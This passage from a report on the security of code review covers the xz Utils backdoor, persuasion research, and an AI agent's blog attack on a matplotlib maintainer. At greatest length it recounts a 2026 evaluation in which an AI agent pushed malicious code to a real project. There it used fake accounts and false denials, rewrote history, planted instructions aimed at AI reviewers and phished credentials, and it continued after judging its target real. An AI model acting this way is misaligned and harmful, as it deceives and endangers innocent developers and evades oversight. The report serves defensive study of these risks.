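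A maintainer accepted the fourth patch, which turned out to be valid. According to the board, the researchers had tried to write an invalid change and failed because they did not understand how that part of the kernel worked. They still presented it as incorrect in their paper, which they later withdrew. The valid patch entered the kernel's repository, according to the board's report, although Lu wrote that all four had been stopped in review. The kernel developers ignored a fifth patch, which the researchers described as a genuine attempt at a fix. It was sent under one of the false names, "James Bond", which the developers by then knew was not real.

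The board concluded that the review process had worked as intended. It did work on these patches, but three rejections are very weak evidence of a high catch rate. A process that catches only half of such patches would still catch all three one time in eight. The senders were also strangers with no record of good work, so the test shows little about how maintainers would treat the same faults from someone they had trusted for years.

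Ordinary review did less well in the board's other task. Kernel developers re-reviewed 435 commits that the project had already accepted, nearly all from people connected with the Minnesota group. They judged 349 to be correct. Another 39 needed fixing, 25 had been wrong but already had a later correction, and one was a faulty commit that its author asked to have removed. The 39 seem to include the valid patch from the study, which had to be removed because of the false name. So about 15% of the commits had been faulty when they were accepted. Lu stated that the group had sent all its pre-study patches in good faith, as attempts to fix bugs.

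That 15% is the share of accepted commits that were faulty, not the share of faulty commits that reviewers missed. To calculate the second figure, the board would have needed to know how many faulty patches from the group the maintainers had rejected. The re-reviewers also had an advantage over the original reviewers because they had been told to expect trouble. In the experiments on security instructions, too, people who were looking for faults found some that others had missed.

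These two results don't show that deliberate faults are easier to catch than accidental ones, because the first comes from three patches by strangers and the second from hundreds by contributors with a good reputation. They do suggest that faulty code can pass review even when nobody intends to deceive the reviewer, and an attacker needs to get only one fault through.

Nobody knows what share of malicious changes reviewers catch in ordinary work. To calculate it, researchers would have to count the malicious changes that reviewers missed, and many of those may never come to light. Rejected ones can also go uncounted because they look like honest mistakes. In the Minnesota case, the maintainer who rejected one of the patches took its sender for an obviously junior contributor and spent time teaching them how to do it properly. If the researchers had not published their work, the patch would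 presumably still look like a beginner's error in the archive.

Experiments cannot easily measure how often reviewers catch malicious changes at work. Every participant in the studies by Braz and colleagues received code with a vulnerability in it, while a reviewer at work may read thousands of harmless changes before seeing a malicious one, or may never see one. People may well look less carefully for something they have never seen. A realistic test would have to hide a few harmless faults among a working team's normal pull requests over months, without telling the reviewers which changes were tests. A company could do this with its employees' general consent and safeguards to keep the faults out of its product. It would then learn how often its reviewers catch the planted faults, although a real attacker might use different ones.

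## How persuasion and pressure change a reviewer's decision

A reviewer can read a dangerous line and still approve it. Suppose Omar wonders whether the thumbnail generator can handle the 20-megabyte pictures that Sam's change would allow. If Sam replies that it can, and Omar believes him and approves, Sam has persuaded him. The third of the five links fails because Omar no longer sees any harm. If Sam instead replies that customers are waiting, and Omar approves while still worried, Omar has given in to pressure and the fourth link fails.

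GitHub records the same approval whether a reviewer was persuaded or pressured, but the remedies differ. Better evidence helps a reviewer who has come to believe something false, but it does much less for one who already doubts the change and approves it to avoid the consequences of objecting.

### How a reviewer comes to believe a change is safe

Persuasion usually starts with an explanation of the change. Reviewers need one because a diff doesn't show why the author changed the code, but a clear explanation can make an unsafe change look as sensible as a safe one. Comments inside the code may have a similar effect. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) showed 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a programming problem, some with comments and some without, and measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled them. The comments significantly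 affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, whatever their expertise. This evidence is indirect because the programmers were writing code, not approving it, but it gives no reason to think that experienced people ignore comments and judge only the code.

The remedy is evidence the reviewer can reproduce. Sam can supply a picture and a test command for Omar to run himself, instead of writing that large pictures work. Many reviewers say they already prefer this kind of evidence. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 41.0% of 239 practitioners said that tests of the risky behaviour were what most often satisfied them about a human author's change, and 15.9% named the author's explanation. Yet when the same people listed all the ways they verify complicated logic, 52.6% included trusting the author's reasoning.

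A record of good contributions influences reviewers even more. 77.9% of respondents said the author's track record affects their initial trust in a human author's change. A track record is a sensible guide to mistakes, since someone whose last fifty changes were sound will probably send another sound one. But it is a poor guide to intentions, because an attacker can do useful work until reviewers trust them and then submit a malicious change.

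Apparent agreement can also persuade a maintainer. A maintainer who reads requests for a change from four accounts may assume that four people independently need it, but one person can open all four accounts, as an AI agent did in the July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute. Required approval partly guards against this because strangers' comments don't count towards the required number, though they can still influence the maintainer whose approval does. A maintainer who can't tell whether several unknown accounts belong to different people should probably give them no more weight than one.

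### Why a reviewer approves despite doubts

Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what they typically do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in the time available. For a human author's change, 44.7% said they ask for specific evidence and 19.4% said they block the change until someone resolves the question. Another 19.8% said they approve it and write down the doubt, which will help whoever investigates a failure but doesn't stop the code from merging. They gave this answer even though the question didn't mention anyone pressing them to approve.

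Urgency makes this situation more common by cutting the time for checking, and it makes refusal look like the cause of whatever goes wrong in the meantime. Some changes really are urgent, such as a fix for a vulnerability that criminals are already exploiting. But the author of a change benefits from a short deadline, so someone else should set it, such as the person in charge of releases. The team can keep a separate procedure for emergencies. Any other change should wait by default when time runs out.

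A junior reviewer may not raise a problem with a senior engineer's change, either because they assume the engineer has already thought of it or because they see it clearly but don't want to argue with someone who influences promotions. Guilt mostly affects reviewers who are behind with their work. A volunteer who has left a contributor waiting for two months may feel that another objection would be unfair, even when the objection is sound.

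A tired reviewer finds it harder to object, because each objection means writing it, defending it and then reading a new version. Fatigue can arise without anyone intending it, though an author can add to it by answering each objection with a long reply.

### What the author's name and rank do

Several experiments have kept the code the same and changed what reviewers know about its author. In one by Huang and colleagues, 37 students reviewed pull requests labeled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine, and accepted those labeled as a machine's less often. Rahman and colleagues describe the difference as small, and point out that the supposed machine was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models.

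A much larger experiment at Microsoft in late 2025 found no such penalty. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 engineers each review the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether each piece was labeled as the work of a junior or a very senior engineer, and whether that engineer had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or of the author's competence. Nearly all the participants (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, so its use may no longer have seemed remarkable. The label also described a person who had used AI as a tool, whereas Huang's students thought a machine had worked alone.

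Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when a senior colleague had supposedly written it. The effect was small, about 0.15 on a standardised scale for the code as a whole, and reviewers left just as many comments either way. Butler and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they would approve the code, so we can't tell from the experiment how many decisions rank would change. The result does suggest that reviewers would judge an attacker's code somewhat more favourably if it came from a senior engineer's stolen account.

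Field data alone can't separate bias from real differences in quality. Butler and colleagues cite an analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which the odds of meeting strong resistance were about 62% lower for senior engineers than for junior ones. The senior engineers' code may have been better. By comparing that gap with their own results, Butler and colleagues estimate very roughly that bias could explain a third of it.

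Labelling code as AI-written might make reviewers more suspicious and so help them find more faults, but the evidence is mixed. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), a laboratory study with 28 students, those who knew that an AI had written the code were better at checking and repairing it. The larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, described earlier, found no clear effect of an AI label. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents said they were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when the automated tests had passed. This was true for all eight kinds of change in the survey. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 people gave the AI's change a lower rating than a human's and 21 gave it a higher one. The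 question about AI always came second and was worded differently, which probably exaggerates the gap.

One response to bias is to hide the author's name from the reviewer. In a field experiment at Google, 300 engineers carried out 5,217 reviews without seeing who had written the code. Reviewers paid less attention to the balance of power between themselves and the author, but they could often guess who the author was, and anonymity made it harder to settle questions by talking. Anonymity also has a security drawback, because it hides when a change comes from a stranger or from a colleague who has never touched that part of the program.

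### How an attacker became a maintainer of xz Utils

The attack on the compression library xz Utils used nearly all these methods over more than two years. Lasse Collin had maintained the library alone for years in his spare time. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, development was sometimes slow and other people's patches often languished.

In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to open-source projects. One early change, to a project other than xz, replaced a function with a variant long recognised as less secure. According to an Ars Technica article that Schneier quotes in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, nobody noticed at the time. Jia Tan began submitting patches to xz that October, and the first ones were small and harmless.

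In April 2022 Jia Tan sent another patch to the project's public mailing list. Within days somebody called Jigar Kumar, who had never written there before, complained that patches waited for years. In May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether Collin still maintained the Java version of the library. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan had been helping him and might take on a bigger role.

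The complaints became more personal in June. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but his health had limited what he could do and this was an unpaid hobby. Ens sympathised and suggested that he hand over one of the two versions. At the end of the month Collin answered that he had long thought about finding a co-maintainer, but it would have to be someone with the skills, the time and a lasting interest. He added that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. Many people who have since read the messages believe that Kumar and Ens worked with Jia Tan or were the same person, but nobody has proved it.

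Jia Tan then gained formal authority in steps. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan wrote the summary for the next release in September 2022 and joined the project's GitHub organisation in October. In November, Collin named himself and Jia Tan as maintainers and changed the bug report address to reach them both. On 30 December, about eight months after Kumar's first complaint, Jia Tan merged a batch of commits directly into the repository.

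Jia Tan then did ordinary maintenance for more than a year before adding the backdoor in February 2024. Collin, whose account name is Larhzu, states in *xz backdoor* that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the malicious code and that Jia Tan created and signed their release archives. Jia Tan and other little-known accounts urged Linux distributions to adopt the new versions. Some test distributions did, as did openSUSE Tumbleweed, which people use for everyday work.

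Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024. He was not reviewing xz when he noticed that remote logins on a test system were using too much processor time. He traced the delay to the library and published his findings on 29 March. LWN judged that he had probably caught the backdoor before anyone could exploit it.

The case is difficult because the pressure was reasonable on its face. Patches were waiting, Collin needed help, and Jia Tan had been useful. The senders of the 2022 messages asked him to share authority, not to approve harmful code. He would have found nothing wrong with Jia Tan's patches at that stage, however carefully he had read them.

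Once Jia Tan was a maintainer, a required approval would have offered little protection. Jia Tan could have approved other people's changes, and Collin, the only other maintainer, would have had to approve Jia Tan's. Collin had wanted a colleague because he had little time for review, and by then he had good reason to trust Jia Tan. Part of the malicious code was also missing from the public repository, so he could have approved every change there without seeing that part.

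Sharing responsibility can relieve an overworked maintainer, but it is also what the attackers asked for. It helps to share the work before the authority. A new colleague can sort bug reports and test and review patches for a long time without being able to merge or publish anything. The people who complain about delays shouldn't influence who becomes a maintainer. In larger projects, several established maintainers can make that decision together, so that no one person is the target. A lone volunteer can't do this unless the companies that depend on the software provide money or people.

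According to Collin's statement, he had kept sole access to the project's main website and the repositories on it, while Jia Tan had access to what was hosted on GitHub. When GitHub suspended both their accounts, Collin could still publish information and continue the project there.

### An AI agent's attack on a matplotlib volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent openly pressured a reviewer, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib. Willison (2026) describes in the blog entry *12th February 2026* how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request for a minor speed improvement. The pull request answered a beginner-level issue that the project had reserved for human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Shambaugh closed the pull request.

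The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh, which accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later published an apology. Its anonymous operator eventually came forward and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. In a post archived by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh notes that the operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

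The pull request stayed closed, so the pressure failed in its immediate purpose, but Shambaugh lost time and some of his reputation. In a follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side. Ars Technica then ran an article attributing quotations to him that he had never written, and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them.

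Shambaugh was in a stronger position than Collin. He had fellow maintainers and a rule to point to, the proposed improvement was minor, and an angry blog post by an agent was easy to recognise as an attack. His refusal does not show that reviewers generally withstand such treatment. Those who refuse can tell the story with some pride, but a reviewer who gave in would have little reason to publish it and might not know that an agent was responsible.

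A right to refuse a change without giving reasons would help reviewers resist pressure. Any reason a maintainer gives can become the subject of the next argument, and an agent can keep arguing with almost no effort while the maintainer spends an evening on each reply. With this right, the reviewer can close the pull request and stop replying. The project should announce the right in advance, so that people see a refusal as the project's decision and an attacker has less to gain by naming one person. Honest newcomers would lose explanations they could learn from, and a lazy or prejudiced maintainer could use the rule to avoid justifying a bad decision. The right therefore works better as an option than as routine practice. Inside a company, a reviewer could give the reasons privately to someone other than the author.

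### How persuasive AI systems are

The agent's blog post was crude. AI systems have been much better at changing people's minds in controlled experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

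| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

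The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

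The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

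Persuasion was far weaker when it was hidden in everyday chatbot use than when it was open. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

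The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world.

### Whether these results apply to code

Code reviewers can't ignore the author's case the way a voter can ignore a chatbot, because reading it is part of their job. A pull request with a long description and prompt answers to every comment is therefore more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of quiet argument. The effects fade within months, but that offers little protection because an approval only has to last until the merge.

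In other ways, a reviewer is better placed to resist persuasion than the participants in the political experiments, who had no particular duty to get the answer right and had at most £1 at stake in the donations. A reviewer usually knows the program and may have to repair it. Knowledge offers some protection, though perhaps not much. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

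The most important difference is that a reviewer can run code to see whether it works, which nobody can do with a policy proposal. If an agent tells Omar that the thumbnail generator can handle a 20-megabyte picture, he can test it with one instead of judging how convincing the agent sounds.

Being able to check a claim protects a reviewer only if he checks it. AI systems can spread false beliefs even about facts that people could check. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The systems could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Instructing the systems to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, but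 a reviewer can't count on a malicious code author to give that instruction.

Warning reviewers about persuasion might help, but the evidence conflicts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's effect on their belief in conspiracies, while depriving the AI of facts and counterarguments did. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning reduced persuasion in two studies with 3,208 people. Reviewers already know that an author wants approval, so warning them only of this may add little.

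The closest evidence on technical judgement comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a programme of advice for farms. Participants faced four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, the researchers secretly picked one option at random and had the agent argue for it honestly. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among those who had already stated a preference, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other option and 6% switched when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial.

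The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but it had less influence on that decision. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of participants recommended doing so, against 36% when it favoured something else. The difference was not statistically significant in so small a group. According to the researchers, the agent had less influence here because the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on a threshold for the programme's effectiveness. People therefore seem harder to sway when a decision depends partly on numbers.

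But the agent had already influenced how they calculated the number. In an exploratory analysis, the options it happened to favour in the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. When participants were asked afterwards to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

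Both options were reasonable, so these analysts weren't making mistakes, and they were working with the agent rather than checking someone else's work. But the same thing could easily happen in code review. It may be much easier to persuade Omar that a test is fair than that a failing test has passed. If the agent that wrote the change also chose the test pictures, he can reproduce its result exactly and learn only that those pictures work. Reproducible evidence is therefore more useful when the reviewer can vary the inputs. Omar might try a picture in another format or upload ten at once, preferably before reading the agent's account of what it tested.

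Running the program can show that a 20-megabyte upload succeeds, but not that the change does nothing else, because hidden code may act only under conditions the reviewer never tries. The backdoored xz library still compressed files correctly, and Freund found the backdoor only because it happened to slow down something he was measuring. A reviewer still has to judge whether a change has a second purpose by reading the code and trusting its author, and this is the judgment that persuasion can affect most.

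## The July 2026 test in which an AI agent pressed a maintainer to approve malicious code

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project through persuasion and pressure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running the agent in an evaluation and had not told it to approach anyone. The project never merged the code. AISI had a log of the agent's actions, so the case is unusually well documented from the attacker's side.

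### What AISI was testing

AISI tests how well AI agents can break into computer networks by using cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran this test 122 times with seven models, on one existing range and one new range. It gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full capabilities. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

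In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected customers, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are a poor basis for comparing the models. It is a little fairer to count runs, and Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. Even that comparison is uncertain. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two under matching conditions.

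Some runs were harder than AISI intended because agents on the more difficult range were mistakenly given the prompt for the easier one, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that this prompt put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack it anyway in seven of ten such runs. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but that this is not a full explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to deceive people, nor had it specifically prohibited deception.

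### From the pull request to the refusal

The agent in the most serious case first tried permitted methods and failed. It then searched GitHub for anything connected with the exercise and found a repository whose name matched a word from the exercise's theme. That repository led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the test network's records. Neither developer was connected to AISI, but the agent reasoned that a machine inside the range would install the second developer's project, myNetwork, and that malicious code in it would let the agent into the range.

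The agent opened a pull request that combined the malicious code with a working bug fix, and commented that it had reviewed the change and believed it was ready to merge. It also wrote to both developers under invented names. Some messages argued for the merge, and others carried malicious files. In a separate bug report, the agent hid instructions for any AI coding tools that might read it. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, includes a fake bot message to the next AI agent, stating that the pull request was approved and only needed to be merged.

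Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, then posted a public warning that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied this, rewrote the branch's history to remove the evidence, and said the suspicious code was an accidental leftover from private testing. At the same time, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent replaced the malicious code with a new variant. The Hacker News counts three versions of the malicious code in all.

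The agent then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It had planned to post this comment a few minutes after its earlier denial so that the two would not look coordinated. The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI. According to SC Media, he told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help evaluate it, which confirmed that the code was malicious. The maintainer eventually closed the pull request for security reasons.

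The effort lasted about 34 hours. When people challenged the pull request, the agent considered continuing under a new identity, and XenoSpectrum reports that it kept attacking until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. AISI's security staff discovered the activity separately on 28 July, when their monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. A Reuters report reprinted by Carrier Management (2026) says that AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm and that GitHub suspended the fake accounts.

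### Who noticed and who refused

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code and refusing to approve it, and a suspicious member of the public with opening the code in a secure environment. The order of events is clearer in press accounts of the technical report, where Demir is "PERSON_C". Demir raised the alarm in public, and the maintainer then closed the pull request. The maintainer may already have had doubts, but nobody has published evidence of them.

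Demir had no role in the project and was not a required approver. He found the pull request by chance, according to OODA Loop's *How a Texas student blew the whistle*. His warning was an ordinary comment that did not block the merge, so it worked only because the maintainer took it seriously.

AISI's public report does not mention whether the project required an approval. In the institute's later research, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as opening and merging pull requests within about a minute. If that is accurate, the maintainer merged their own changes without a second person's approval. The agent, as an outsider, still needed the maintainer's agreement. Ordinary permissions therefore held the change back, a passer-by noticed the harm, and the maintainer refused the change.

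The case is less reassuring for companies. If Sam's pull request at the photo-sharing service contained malicious code, an outsider like the student in Texas couldn't read it because the repository would be private, so Omar would have to notice the problem himself.

### What happened when researchers told the model its target was real

The agent reasoned inconsistently about causing harm. Early on, it ruled out another method because of the harm it would do in the real world. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the agent later concluded that it was on the real GitHub and that the consequences were genuine, but carried on. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That may not fully explain the incident, since an agent simply doing what it was asked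 might have left the maintainer alone once it knew the maintainer was an innocent outsider.

AISI published the results of a further investigation in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the July run with different information. It relied on compaction, a routine step in long tasks that replaces the agent's full history with a summary of the work so far.

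The researchers had the system summarise the record from just before the agent submitted its malicious change. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 clarifications, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the evaluation and that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions. A simulator without internet access made up the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached a real project.

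With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but the researchers detected no change in its behaviour. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they then added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", the number fell to three of 25 runs.

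If a persistent account is run by an AI agent, telling it that the maintainer is a real person and that its code could hurt users may not change what it does, since that kind of information made no difference in this test. The maintainer can close the pull request regardless of how the agent responds.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its responses cited a file in the repository with instructions for Claude as a sign that the target was staged, although many human developers keep such a file. About half cited the maintainer's invitation to contribute, which is normal in open-source software. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training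 favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. They lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

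### Whether newer models behave better

To test whether the July attack was an isolated event, the researchers wrote 100 other simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking task with a specified target, a summary of failed attempts, and a way to contact outsiders such as open-source maintainers. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

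| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
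| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, while each new OpenAI model in the comparison attacked more than the one before. GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but it held back mostly because an attack seemed difficult, so it might try more often where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it filled its available memory. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs and tried to influence a human reviewer in 6%.

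The models' suspicions about the test make these figures harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might behave differently if it believed it was on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so much more often, and they may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

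Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's study. The company repeatedly restarted the main run from one point. Mythos 5 launched the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

The two organisations therefore agree that Mythos 5 was much worse than Anthropic's later models, but they differ on the cause of the improvement. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the later models were merely cautious under observation. The cause matters to maintainers because better training would presumably reduce the number of malicious pull requests they receive, whereas caution only during suspected tests would not.

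Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi and colleagues, who are more cautious about monitoring in general, note that in another of Anthropic's incidents, a company monitor that checks records afterwards would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Both statements could be true, since they concern different incidents. The monitor belongs to whoever runs the agent, so a maintainer who receives a pull request from an unknown account can't know whether one is in use.

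### How narrow the margin was

There is a good case that human review worked. The agent had a working bug fix to offer, several invented identities and more than a day to argue, but it failed to get the code merged. Earlier, during one of Anthropic's own evaluations, Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, a public registry where people can publish Python packages without a maintainer's approval. The Hacker News reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within an hour. The two incidents aren't a controlled experiment, but their outcomes differ as one would expect if having to convince a maintainer makes a difference.

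Demir's method also supports this reading, since running the code gave him a result that the invented supporters could not change.

AISI nevertheless judged that the agent came close to succeeding in several cases, because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Nobody had assigned Demir to read the pull request, and he might easily have trusted the two confident replies over his own judgement. When he tested one of the agent's scripts, the agent briefly gained access to his isolated environment and searched it for GitHub credentials. It retrieved nothing, but a less careful person might have run the script on an ordinary computer.

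According to SC Media, some of the agent's emails also carried malicious downloads meant to steal the developers' GitHub credentials, so that it could merge the pull request itself whatever the maintainer thought of the code. Requiring a second approval guards against this only if the project has a second maintainer.

GitHub does not run automated checks on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer allows them, so the agent's checks were left waiting. This barrier limits what a stranger's code can do before anyone has looked at it, but it prevents a merge only if the project requires the checks to pass.

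Mythos 5 also tried to manipulate AI reviewers, which might have noticed the malicious code sooner than a busy maintainer. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined the eight other runs with unsanctioned actions and found that in five of them the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to embed instructions to steer the reviewer.

"Narrow" is a judgement, because AISI's report does not say how close the maintainer came to merging the pull request, or whether he or she ever considered it. The maintainer might have rejected it without Demir's help, but a safeguard that depends on a passer-by is still unreliable.

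### What one refusal says about the catch rate

The three rejected patches in the Minnesota test were weak evidence of a high catch rate, and a single refusal is even weaker. It shows little more than that the catch rate is above zero. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 90% of such attacks, researchers would need about 29 independent attempts without a miss, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

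The three versions of the malicious code do not count as three separate attempts, because after Demir's first warning, everyone reading the discussion had reason to suspect the next version, which made it much easier to catch. It is also unclear whose catch rate the refusal would measure, since Demir found the malware but was not responsible for the merge, and the maintainer refused after someone had explained what was wrong.

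Attacks that reviewers miss usually stay hidden, so the known cases make review look more successful than it is. This case is better evidence than most in that respect, because AISI found the pull request through its own monitoring and would presumably have found it even if the maintainer had merged it. The institute has since scanned around 40,000 records of earlier evaluations, according to iTnews. Such a search can find attempts that no reviewer noticed, but only by agents that AISI was running.

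The replays measure how often a model attacks. Although they include thousands of runs, they cannot show how often a real maintainer would merge the code, because the maintainers in them were simulated.

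## How people review changes written by AI agents

The student who exposed the malicious code in July had time to run it in isolation, but a reviewer with a long queue may not. Coding agents make changes much easier to produce, though somebody still has to read them.

### The time available for each change

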